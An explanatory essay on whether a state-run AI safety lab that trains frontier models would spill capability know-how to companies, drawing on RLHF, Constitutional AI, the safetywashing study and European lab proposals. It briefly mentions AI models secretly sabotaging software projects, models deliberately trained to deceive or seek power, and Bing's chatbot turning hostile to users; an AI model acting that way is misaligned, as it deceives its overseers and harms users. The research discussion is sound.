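# Whether a government AI safety lab that trains frontier models would speed up commercial AI

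## Government safety labs, frontier training and the spillover argument

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence at the time. Private companies train almost all frontier models, and governments worried about their safety have mostly set up institutes to test them. Some researchers and officials want to go further and have a public body train frontier models itself, so that scientists can study how these systems work and fail without asking a company for access. This government safety lab would be run or funded by the state, with the stated purpose of making AI safe.

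A government lab that trains frontier models would need much of the know-how that companies guard, and it would probably discover some things they do not know. Its staff would write papers and software, and many would eventually take other jobs. If enough of what they learned reached AI companies, a project meant to make AI safer could lead to more capable AI sooner. The seriousness of this risk depends a good deal on what the lab is supposed to do, and proposals differ widely on that.

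### Why a government would train its own models

Samuel Hammond, an economist, made an early version of the case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). His project would bring the heads of the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. It would use the companies' talent to build government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research and to train risky models inside those facilities. It would also give outside scientists large models to study and the government a platform for training models for its own use. Ordinary commercial work would carry on. A company building a model slightly stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose its plans, accept audits and keep the model closed. The largest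 training runs could take place only in the government's data centres.

Unlike ordinary regulation, Hammond's proposal would have the government pay for models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors". He thought this was the only way to learn what such models can do years before companies could afford to sell them. He also thought that the market leaves whole areas of model design unexplored. No company was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model while accepting lower performance to make its inner workings easier to understand. It also would not make sense for a company to train a model to misbehave on purpose to see how deception or power-seeking arises, but a sealed state facility might do so.

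Hammond's cost estimates are out of date. He put the upper estimate for training GPT-4 at $200 million and the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, and supposed that several billion dollars would let a lab explore well past the frontier. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that by January 2025 Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in a year. That sum covers far more than one training run, but it suggests that a state lab on Hammond's budget would no longer be years ahead of anyone. It would have to spend much more or settle for the unusual, uncommercial models that companies neglect. The choice affects spillover because companies would have more to learn from a lab that was ahead of them.

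Others have reached similar conclusions by considering cost and security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations could be possible by 2030, compared with about 10²⁶ for the largest at the time of writing, and expects such a run to cost more than almost any company could pay. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that the private sector cannot keep very powerful AI safe and secure.

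Many of the rival proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of equipment. The projects have little in common. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sketched a single civilian project into which companies and countries would gradually merge their efforts. It would first build secure chips and data centres, then work out how to scale AI safely, then scale it well past human level and distribute smaller versions around the world. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described one facility for all frontier training runs, with an international agency supervising how it shares the resulting models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a new European institution costing €30–35 billion over its first three years, which would work on trustworthy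 general-purpose AI and help European industry. Renda (2024), in *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, listed other European candidates, including a "CERN for AI in Science" and an "AI moonshot".

Darryl Wright, who compared such proposals for a course in 2023, complained that it is often unclear whether they aim at safety or capabilities. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) separates the two by proposing a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread beneficial systems and an AI Safety Project for research. It also warns that the safety project could struggle to get adequate access to models, which is a good reason to want the project to train its own.

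The spillover worry depends mostly on whether the lab would replace the companies or work alongside them. If Brundage's project absorbed the leading developers, hardly any outside company would be left to speed up, apart from what he calls "rogue projects". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that a government project might buy up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The worry applies fully only to a public lab working alongside a competitive industry, which is what the European plans envisage and what Hammond's lower tiers would leave in place.

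Existing safety institutes differ from a lab that trains frontier models because they mainly evaluate models that companies have already trained. This work is much smaller in scale than frontier training. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had about $10 million a year in mid-2025, to an annual budget of $67–155 million. By an estimate the memo cites, even the enlarged centre could do its testing on a secure cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and xAI's Colossus cluster has 200,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that would experiment on existing models, and perhaps build small ones, because building an industry-scale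 model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. People who test models learn how to measure and break them without having to learn how to keep 16,000 chips running for weeks.

### What a frontier training effort leaves behind

To train a frontier model, staff first collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and decide in what proportions to mix the sources. In pretraining, the model learns from this data, typically by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text while an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers. A full-size run is too expensive to repeat, so engineers first test their choices on small models and extrapolate.

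Post-training then shapes how the model answers, reasons and acts. Some of it uses examples of good answers. A growing part uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Staff must build environments for this, such as a software project with a bug and a set of tests, or a simulated office computer with a job to finish. Each environment needs a scoring rule that the model cannot satisfy by cheating. Every stage of training depends on cluster engineering, which means splitting one model across thousands of chips, moving data between them fast enough, and recovering when some chips inevitably fail.

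A training recipe is the full set of choices behind a training run, from data mix and architecture to post-training steps and last-minute fixes. Part of what a lab learns is codified knowledge, which people can write down and copy. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by doing and find hard to write down.

| Part of the work | What others can copy | What stays mostly with people |
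|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering code, mixing proportions, the data sets themselves | Judgement about which sources help, and memory of those that did not |
| Pretraining | Architecture, optimiser settings, schedule, results from small trial runs | Telling a harmless wobble in a run from the start of a failure |
| Post-training | Example answers, scoring models, order of the stages | A feel for which improvements damage something else |
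| Reinforcement-learning environments | Tasks, simulators, scoring rules | Knack for writing tasks that a model cannot game |
| Cluster engineering | Training software, configuration files, fault logs | Diagnosing faults that appear only at large scale |

Very little in the table is specific to safety. A filter that removes junk from a safety lab's data would work equally well on a company's. A lab that wants to study how a capable model comes to deceive people must first have one, and the steps to get there are largely those a company would take. The results of failed experiments, which seldom appear in papers, can also save a competitor months of work.

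Some parts of a public lab's training know-how would probably be more valuable to outsiders than others. The Centre for Future Generations argued in early 2025, using the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example, that progress had come to depend less on imitating human data and more on reinforcement learning in post-training and on techniques applied while a model is running. If so, a public lab with modest resources is most likely to discover something new in post-training and the design of training environments. It is less likely to do so in running clusters, because that know-how grows with the size of the cluster and companies own the largest ones.

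### What counts as spillover

Capability spillover means knowledge, tools or skills from the lab's training work that companies use to make AI generally more capable, though the lab did not aim for this. Each condition in this definition has borderline cases.

The lab's best model could be stolen. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, points out that a trained model's weights amount to a single computer file, and cites RAND Corporation research suggesting that even large investments in security may not keep out the best-resourced states. A thief who merely runs the model learns little about how to make the next one, so the theft is a grave harm but counts as proliferation, not spillover. It becomes spillover if a company uses the stolen model to help build better AI, which it could do without the lab's recipe by working out the architecture from the file, training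 its own model on the stolen model's answers, or using the stolen model for AI research.

When a lab deliberately releases a model, whether the commercial benefit counts as spillover depends on the lab's motive. If the lab publishes the weights so that businesses can build on them, that is technology transfer, the deliberate passing of a public laboratory's results to companies by licence, joint research, open release or spin-off. If it publishes the same weights so that academics can study deception, and a company uses them to improve a coding assistant, that is spillover. The effect on the company is the same either way. The condition "without the lab having aimed at that" is therefore useful for judging whether a lab has kept to its mission, but not for measuring how much faster AI develops. Any estimate of the speed-up has to include both technology transfer and spillover.

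News that something is possible also counts as spillover from the lab's training work, even if it contains little information. A lab might release no code or weights but still reveal that a certain kind of training worked at ten times the usual scale. Companies would then know where to invest and could skip months of wondering whether the idea was a dead end. This is awkward for Hammond, whose project is meant to show early what very large models can do. If a government acts on such a discovery by warning the public or tightening the rules, it also reveals much of the discovery to companies.

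Hammond's project draws on company experts and receives company plans in confidence, so much of the knowledge inside it would come from industry. If a method goes from a company to the lab and back to the same company, there is no spillover because the company has gained nothing. If the method reaches a competitor through the lab, the competitor gains even though the lab invented nothing. The leading company is no more advanced than before, but its lead has shrunk, and it may speed up in response. If the lab tests the method at a larger scale and the company that invented it gets the results, only that new evidence is spillover.

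In the last hard case, the government lab slows commercial AI by hiring its engineers. If the lab hires fifty good training engineers, they will most likely come from companies, whose work then slows down. The Federation of American Scientists expects its national laboratory to recruit from the same pools as industry, and Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, say that Europe would probably have to import people from industry to build its clusters. This negative spillover should be subtracted from any speed-up the lab causes, but its size depends on who moves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* doubts whether it is worth diverting safety researchers away from frontier labs. Their departure would not slow capabilities, but it would weaken safety work at the companies building the strongest models.

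### A benefit in Brussels

Safety writers treat these flows as leaks. In European industrial policy they are a large part of the reason for spending the money.

*Building CERN for AI* states the spillover argument most clearly. The blueprint says research must spread outside the institution and provides for this at almost every stage. When a programme ends after five to seven years, the institution would typically open-source its main breakthroughs or license them to partner companies and spin-offs. Visiting scientists and engineers would take techniques back to their home institutions, which the blueprint lists as an advantage of broad membership. The precedent it cites is the World Wide Web, which came out of CERN in 1989 because physicists needed a way to share information. Reddel and Pataki would have the institution pay dividends from commercial models and give data sets and research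 to participating companies. They also count the experience researchers gain from training large models as a benefit in itself.

Officials have taken the same view. In February 2026 the European Commission offered one project up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's public supercomputers for a year, on condition that it train a model of at least 400 billion parameters (weights), according to *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The Commission expects open models that businesses across Europe can use. On 2 December 2026 the Commission and Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative, a research lab that will combine public computing power with private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*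 (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab will have over €1 billion in initial funding, start operating in the second quarter of 2027, and aim to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

The Centre for Future Generations would open-source the institution's models only while the risks stay tolerable. If the risks grew beyond that, it would license the weights to qualified firms, and it would let customers use the most dangerous models only on the institution's computers. It would also keep sensitive research in a guarded upper tier. But these controls are meant to stop hackers, makers of biological weapons and foreign competitors. If a European company learned to build more capable AI from the institution's work, that would be a success by the blueprint's standards.

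Brundage treats the same flow as a security risk. He suggests dividing up the project's algorithmic secrets so that no single leaker or defector can take all of them, and he notes that companies already struggle to keep secrets because so many people move between them. An engineer who leaves a public lab with a better way to run reinforcement learning is a return on investment under the other plan and a breach under his. Evidence can establish whether such a transfer happens and how large it is, but whether it helps or harms depends on how fast one thinks AI ought to advance.

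### The argument in four premises

Few authors have set the worry out in full. As an argument against a government safety lab that trains frontier models, it needs four premises:

1. Training frontier models for the sake of safety yields knowledge that is useful for making AI more capable in general.
2. That knowledge gets out of the lab.
3. Companies can use it, and do not already have it.
4. It advances capability by more than the safety gained is worth.

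If any of the first three claims is false, it doesn't follow that the lab would speed up AI. If only the fourth is false, the lab makes AI arrive sooner but is still worth having.

Hammond's best reply is that the lab should spend money on runs "with no obvious commercial value". A lab that built only inefficient but readable models would presumably produce fewer techniques that a company could sell. But most of the work in any large run is the same whatever the run is for. An unusual architecture still needs clean data and a working cluster. So the first premise looks likely to hold to some degree for nearly any lab that trains at scale, and the main uncertainty is how much of the lab's output would be both new and general.

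The second premise covers several spillover routes, some of which a lab can control much more than others. A lab can decide not to publish a paper, but it has much less control over what a former employee remembers. A lab that depends on companies for staff or money has more of these routes, and Hammond's version would have company experts in the lab from the first day.

The third premise seems the weakest, because the companies best able to use the lab's techniques are also the likeliest to know them already. Using outside knowledge takes absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise what is valuable and apply it. The leading companies have plenty of it, while a small company may lack both the technique and the thousands of chips needed to benefit from it. Any speed-up also depends on the rediscovery lag, the time companies would have needed to find a technique themselves. If they would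 have found it in six months, and the lab's version takes eight months to reach them and come into use, the lab has not sped them up. The relevant measure is the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier companies reach a capability than they would have if the lab had never trained models.

Some of a government lab's findings could spread and still have little effect on commercial AI. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the lab's findings are of general use, half of those reach people outside it, and a fifth of those are new to a company able to use them. Then one finding in twenty has any effect. But findings are not equally important, and if that one is a new way of training models to reason, it could matter more than everything else the lab ever does. An average over many small improvements is a poor guide to that possibility.

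The fourth premise, which depends on everything else in the argument, compares the speed-up with the gain in safety. Supporters of differential progress want safety to advance relative to capability, and can accept some speed-up if safety gains more. The gain could be considerable, because companies are said to invest little in safety research. The Centre for Future Generations puts it at about 2% of the AI industry's research and development budget. But the lab's safety findings have to reach the companies to do much good, often through the same papers and people as its other findings, so a lab that leaked nothing would also lose part of its benefit. There is also no agreement on how much safety tools would have to improve to justify capability arriving months earlier. Hammond, who believes that AI as capable as people is coming whatever governments do, would accept a few months' speed-up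 for a modest improvement. Someone who thinks that safety research mainly needs more time would want a much larger one.

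## Safety research that also improves general capabilities

Safety researchers have been training models for years, and their work supports the first premise, that training models for safety yields generally useful knowledge. The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It began partly as work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people actually have, and became a standard way to make chatbots useful.

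### Learning from human judgements

Reinforcement learning needs a rule that scores the system's behaviour, which is easy to write for a video game but very hard to write for scrambling an egg. If the rule captures the goal only roughly, the system may score highly while doing something nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this difficulty with concerns about misaligned AI and proposed learning the scoring rule from people.

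In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that the scores predict these choices. If two clips score s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

If two clips have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. If one clip scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that the person will prefer it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit people's recorded choices as well as possible. Meanwhile, the system being trained learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly, and people compare new clips of its behaviour. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and they taught a simulated robot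 to do a backflip with about an hour of their time.

The idea of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings came partly from outside safety research. Christiano and colleagues cite earlier papers on it, from 2011 onwards, and describe their own contribution as making it work with large neural networks and much harder tasks.

OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, which wrote fluently but often ignored instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

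1. Contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from the rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred the newly trained one 85% of the time. Training the larger model this way took under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training bigger models.

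"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, presents RLHF's low "alignment tax" as good for safety. An alignment tax is the loss in a model's other abilities caused by aligning it. Companies may reject a method that causes such a loss, and RLHF caused little, so they would probably adopt it. But a safety method that companies adopt voluntarily is quite likely to improve their products, so methods that are easy to adopt also tend to advance commercial AI.

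People found the new models' answers more useful, but the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests. Mixing some ordinary pretraining back in greatly narrowed the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a pretrained model to a racing car's chassis, since engineers can make a car much faster over a season by improving the parts around the chassis. Its example is OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers improved the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. Ability that a company can draw out of a model this cheaply is as useful to it as new ability.

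Lambert credits RLHF with making possible the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Many companies still doubted they needed RLHF, and he thinks the ones that adopted it early won out. Since late 2023, he writes, some form of preference training has been a minimum requirement for a good model. By then researchers had developed a simpler version, direct preference optimization, which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

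RLHF is now one of several stages of post-training. Much of the innovation in post-training has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether answers are right, so people don't have to compare them. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, about 5% of what it had used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experiment on how such training scales could use 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Lambert says the newer methods build extensively on the ideas and infrastructure of RLHF. If he is right, some of the spillover from RLHF came years later, through a technique that uses little human feedback.

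### The dispute over what RLHF cost

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's team on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) before leaving in 2021, defended that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Some people in AI safety had come to think that RLHF did more harm than good, because it made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems.

Christiano thought the commercial effect of RLHF was small. He believed that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have built it anyway. He also argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities should be a small part of the total, because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. He doubted that holding back would gain much time, since people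 who underestimate AI invest less now and more suddenly later.

In a footnote, he estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He called these figures wild guesses.

Christiano's main critic in the comments replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic also denied that others were about to do the same, saying that the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use. He thought the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would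 have found RLHF, or something equally good, without him.

Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing after the critic explained that the $10 billion was part of a total of $200–500 billion. Christiano then estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have slowed AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly into building very powerful AI. Both estimates are for the effect of releasing ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect.

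Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, was sometimes hostile to users. In a later comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic took Sydney to show how a product turns out with the next-best training method, and judged it commercially unviable. This would be strong evidence against Christiano's claim about imitation, but it depends on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

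Another objection was that Christiano's work did no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters a lot in itself, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The reply is fair, but the point about timing applies to the harm too, because companies also got the method sooner.

Nobody has settled how long others would have needed. Christiano was judging his own work, and both he and the critic were guessing. Later events do not clearly support either view. Reinforcement learning has become far more important to AI companies than it was in early 2023, but direct preference optimization shows that there was more than one way to get the benefits of RLHF. The first premise requires only that safety work produced generally useful knowledge, and here it plainly did.

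Unlike a government lab, OpenAI's alignment team trained its models on prompts from the company's customers and had colleagues ready to put the results into production. A similar discovery at a government lab would probably reach the market later and in rougher form.

### AI feedback and step-by-step grading

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces some of the human judges with a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022, *Constitutional AI*) wanted a way to supervise AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. They also wanted a harmless assistant that would explain its objections instead of dodging the question and, more practically, a way to change a model's objectives without collecting new human labels each time.

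The method uses around ten written principles. In the first stage, the model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. After several rounds of this, the researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and on human judgements about helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful than equally helpful ones trained with human feedback.

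DeepSeek adopted the approach within two years. It used the model's own votes as feedback on general questions, where no program can check the answer, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The report describes much better results in subjective evaluations and suggests that the approach could help models improve themselves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats AI feedback as one of the ordinary ways to obtain a reward. So a method for supervising AI safely helped a competitor in another country improve its model. However, DeepSeek might well have developed the method on its own. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled early discussions of letting a model predict human judgements, and the idea is natural to try once models are good enough.

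Process supervision, the step-by-step grading of reasoning, has a similar history. Training that rewards only the final answer can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one, and safety researchers worried that a strong model might learn to get approved results by methods people would reject. In process supervision, people or another model mark each step of a solution. Developers train a reward model on these marks, then use it to train the main model or to pick the best of many attempts. OpenAI researchers reported in 2023 that picking answers with such a reward model solved 78% of a sample of competition mathematics problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

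The safety purpose of process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, soon faded. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues observed that people increasingly used "scalable oversight", the term for research on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, to mean step-based feedback and better mathematics scores. But process supervision contributed less than one might expect to the large gains in reasoning that followed. DeepSeek tried step graders while developing R1, decided they were not worth using, and mostly rewarded correct final answers. Safety work had produced a useful technique for improving capabilities, but this cruder method soon overtook it.

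### Findings about how models work

In 2023, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, argued about whether to publish their work. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* considered whether such findings might raise capabilities faster than they helped alignment, and concluded that this depended on how much a given piece of work helped each. One supporter of the field wanted any insight that could significantly advance the frontier to stay within a trusted network, but admitted that this would slow research. A commenter on the post argued that researchers in any field should withhold a finding they strongly suspect would advance capabilities, but that interpretability needed no special caution because it was not especially likely to produce one.

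The best candidate for a safety finding that also improved capabilities is the induction head, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. Induction heads are parts of a model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned Mrs Dalloway once, an induction head helps the model to write "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". H3's designers used copying tasks of this kind in 2022 to work out why earlier alternatives to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, fell behind it, and then designed H3 to do better on those tasks. The designers of Mamba, a successor to H3, used a similar test in 2023.

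Some commercial models now combine layers of this family with standard ones, mainly because the combination processes long texts with less computation. Interpretability research deserves a modest share of the credit for this gain. It supplied a good test for the designs, but their mathematics came from elsewhere. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes the bigger claim that studying the attention mechanism has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Its examples include attention sinks, the tendency of models to direct much of their attention to a few positions in a text regardless of meaning. But it also concedes that much of this work was free-form analysis of the sort any good engineer does, and not what most people mean by interpretability research.

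These gains are all much smaller than the gain from RLHF. A finding about how a model works internally only suggests what to build, and someone must still turn it into a technique that works at scale. A government lab's interpretability team would probably help companies slowly and indirectly, though it could study training runs that outsiders normally don't see.

### Safety tests as training material

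A safety test consists of tasks and a way to score them. If a program does the scoring, the test is also a reinforcement-learning environment, and a company can train on it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning as exceptionally effective where an external tool can verify the result, as in some programming and mathematics. The benefits can extend to other tasks. Lambert notes that models trained on some mathematics problems score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

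To test whether a model will secretly sabotage a software project, a lab needs a realistic project, instructions, and an automatic check that the honest part of the work is correct. Without the part that looks for sabotage, the test is a programming environment that a company would otherwise have to pay for. Tests of whether a model can hack into computers or do research alone are even closer to what companies want to train. A set of dangerous questions that the model should refuse is much less useful to them.

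Developers already train models on material from ordinary benchmarks. The Allen Institute for AI, which named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, used the training portions of two public mathematics benchmarks, along with instructions patterned on a third test. Companies seldom publish the contents of their training environments, so it is hard to tell how often they do the same with safety tests.

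A test can also guide capability work even if no one trains on it. Researchers wrote GPQA, a set of a few hundred graduate-level science questions, in the hope that it would help people learn to supervise AI systems that surpass them. Companies soon adopted it as a headline measure of scientific reasoning and learned from it where their models were weak.

A public lab would probably produce better tests than most academic groups, because it could pay experts to write long tasks and could try them on a frontier model. It would also have a strong reason to publish the tests, since outsiders could not check them otherwise. But once companies train on a test, high scores on it are no longer good evidence of safety, so this reuse would help companies while making the lab's own work less useful.

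### Attempts to measure the overlap

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that safety researchers examine their own work for side effects of this kind, which they call "capabilities externalities". Their questionnaire has six questions on the balance between safety and capability:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
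- How might it hasten general capabilities or the arrival of extreme risks?
- Does it advance tasks that ordinary capabilities research already covers?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, planning, reasoning or following clear instructions?
- In people, does the ability in question go with general intelligence or education?
- Does it improve safety along with, or as a result of, improving other capabilities?

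The first two questions need written answers, and the rest are boxes to tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in the form for several papers. They rate one method for making image classifiers resist inputs designed to fool them favorably, because it lowers ordinary accuracy and raises the cost of training. Another project annotated 25 text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish its experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library to run GPT-2 faster, which Hendrycks and Mazeika list as a contribution to capabilities. The effect was small because similar tools existed, but a lab that trains large models would regularly produce by-products like this.

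RLHF would do badly on these questions, since helpfulness and following instructions are both on the list of general goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making models smarter. But the questionnaire relies on researchers to judge their own work. It also does not measure how large an effect will be, so an honest RLHF researcher in 2017 might have answered it correctly without foreseeing ChatGPT.

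Hendrycks and Mazeika would also object to much of what a government safety lab might do. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. The pair answer that plenty of neglected problems do not require this, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build stronger models and then study those. Supporters of a public lab want one partly because companies do not give outsiders enough access to their models for such study. But a lab could partly meet the objection by training only models that companies had already surpassed.

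Both men later joined Ren and colleagues in trying to measure the overlap. The team combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a single capabilities score for each model. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. The capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. The team then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Higher scores on the safety benchmarks always meant safer behaviour.

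| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for oversight experiments | 0.78 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
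| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks in the top five rows behave like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability. This allows a company to present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

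The study supports the first premise only indirectly. It shows that more capable models tend to score better on certain safety tests, but the premise is that safety work makes models more capable. A team might raise its TruthfulQA score with a narrow fix that improves nothing else. A defence against jailbreaks could include a generally useful training technique, despite the negative correlation. The models also differ in size, data and developer, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of any one method.

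The results also depend on the choice of measure. Ren and colleagues looked at two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the other had a correlation of 0.20. They stress that a low correlation does not make a benchmark a good test of safety. They tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for today's much stronger ones.

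If ministers judge a government lab by benchmarks like those at the top of the table, its staff can succeed simply by building a more capable model.

### Which outputs companies could use most

A safety lab's likely outputs can be roughly ranked from most to least useful for improving AI's general capabilities. The ranking is a judgement based on these cases, and a single unusual discovery could change it.

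1. Training recipes, especially post-training methods. A company can use a better way to filter data or run reinforcement learning with little adaptation, and both RLHF and Constitutional AI passed from safety work into general use.
2. Tasks with automatic graders, above all long tasks in programming and research. Companies need many of these, and good ones are expensive to write.
3. Methods for supervising work that people cannot easily check. They give companies a training signal where no program can verify the answer, but process supervision shows how quickly a cheaper method can displace them.
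4. Interpretability findings. These may suggest a better design or explain a failed training run, though most need a good deal of further engineering.
5. Defences against jailbreaks, monitoring tools and better-calibrated confidence. They can make a product easier to sell to cautious customers without making the model much more able.
6. Measurements of deception, sycophancy or dangerous knowledge, and models deliberately trained to misbehave. A company learns from these mainly what to avoid. The tasks behind the measurements can belong much higher on the list, so a lab might publish the results and keep the tasks and graders to itself.

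## Publishing training methods

Publishing is the spillover route a lab can control most easily. The lab can release anything from one sentence in a talk to a complete public record of a training run, and some of these releases would help companies much more than others.

### What a lab can disclose

| What the lab publishes | What a competent company can do with it | What the company must still supply |
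|---|---|---|
| A finding, such as that a kind of training still works at ten times the scale | Put money into that line of research sooner | The method |
| A method, as a formula or short description | Try it on small models within days | Settings for its own models, and a test at full size |
| A full training recipe | Plan a whole run with fewer trial runs | Data, code and a cluster |
| Code and configuration files | Run the recipe, or lift out the useful parts | Chips, and engineers to adapt the code |
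| Data, tasks and graders | Train on them directly | Very little |
| Weights, including copies saved partway through training | Sell or adapt the model, or train another on its answers | The skill to make a better one |
| Training logs, including failed trials | Compare its own run with a known one and avoid dead ends | Judgement about which differences matter |

Methods are the cheapest of these to copy. Apertus, a pair of language models that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, has an unusual activation function, which is a small formula that a model applies to its internal numbers. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, give it in two lines:

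xIELU(x) = αₚx² + 0.5x, if x > 0

xIELU(x) = αₙ(eˣ − 1) − αₙx + 0.5x, if x ≤ 0

The model learns the values of αₚ and αₙ for each layer during training. An engineer could probably add this to a company's code in an afternoon and find out within days whether it helped a small model.

Full recipes need more adaptation because some of their settings suit only one size of model. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step moves the weights. Its peak was eleven times higher for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model than for the 70-billion-parameter one. A company training a much bigger model would have to find its own value. The Swiss team suspects it set the larger model's rate too low, and says a tight schedule left no time to work out the right one.

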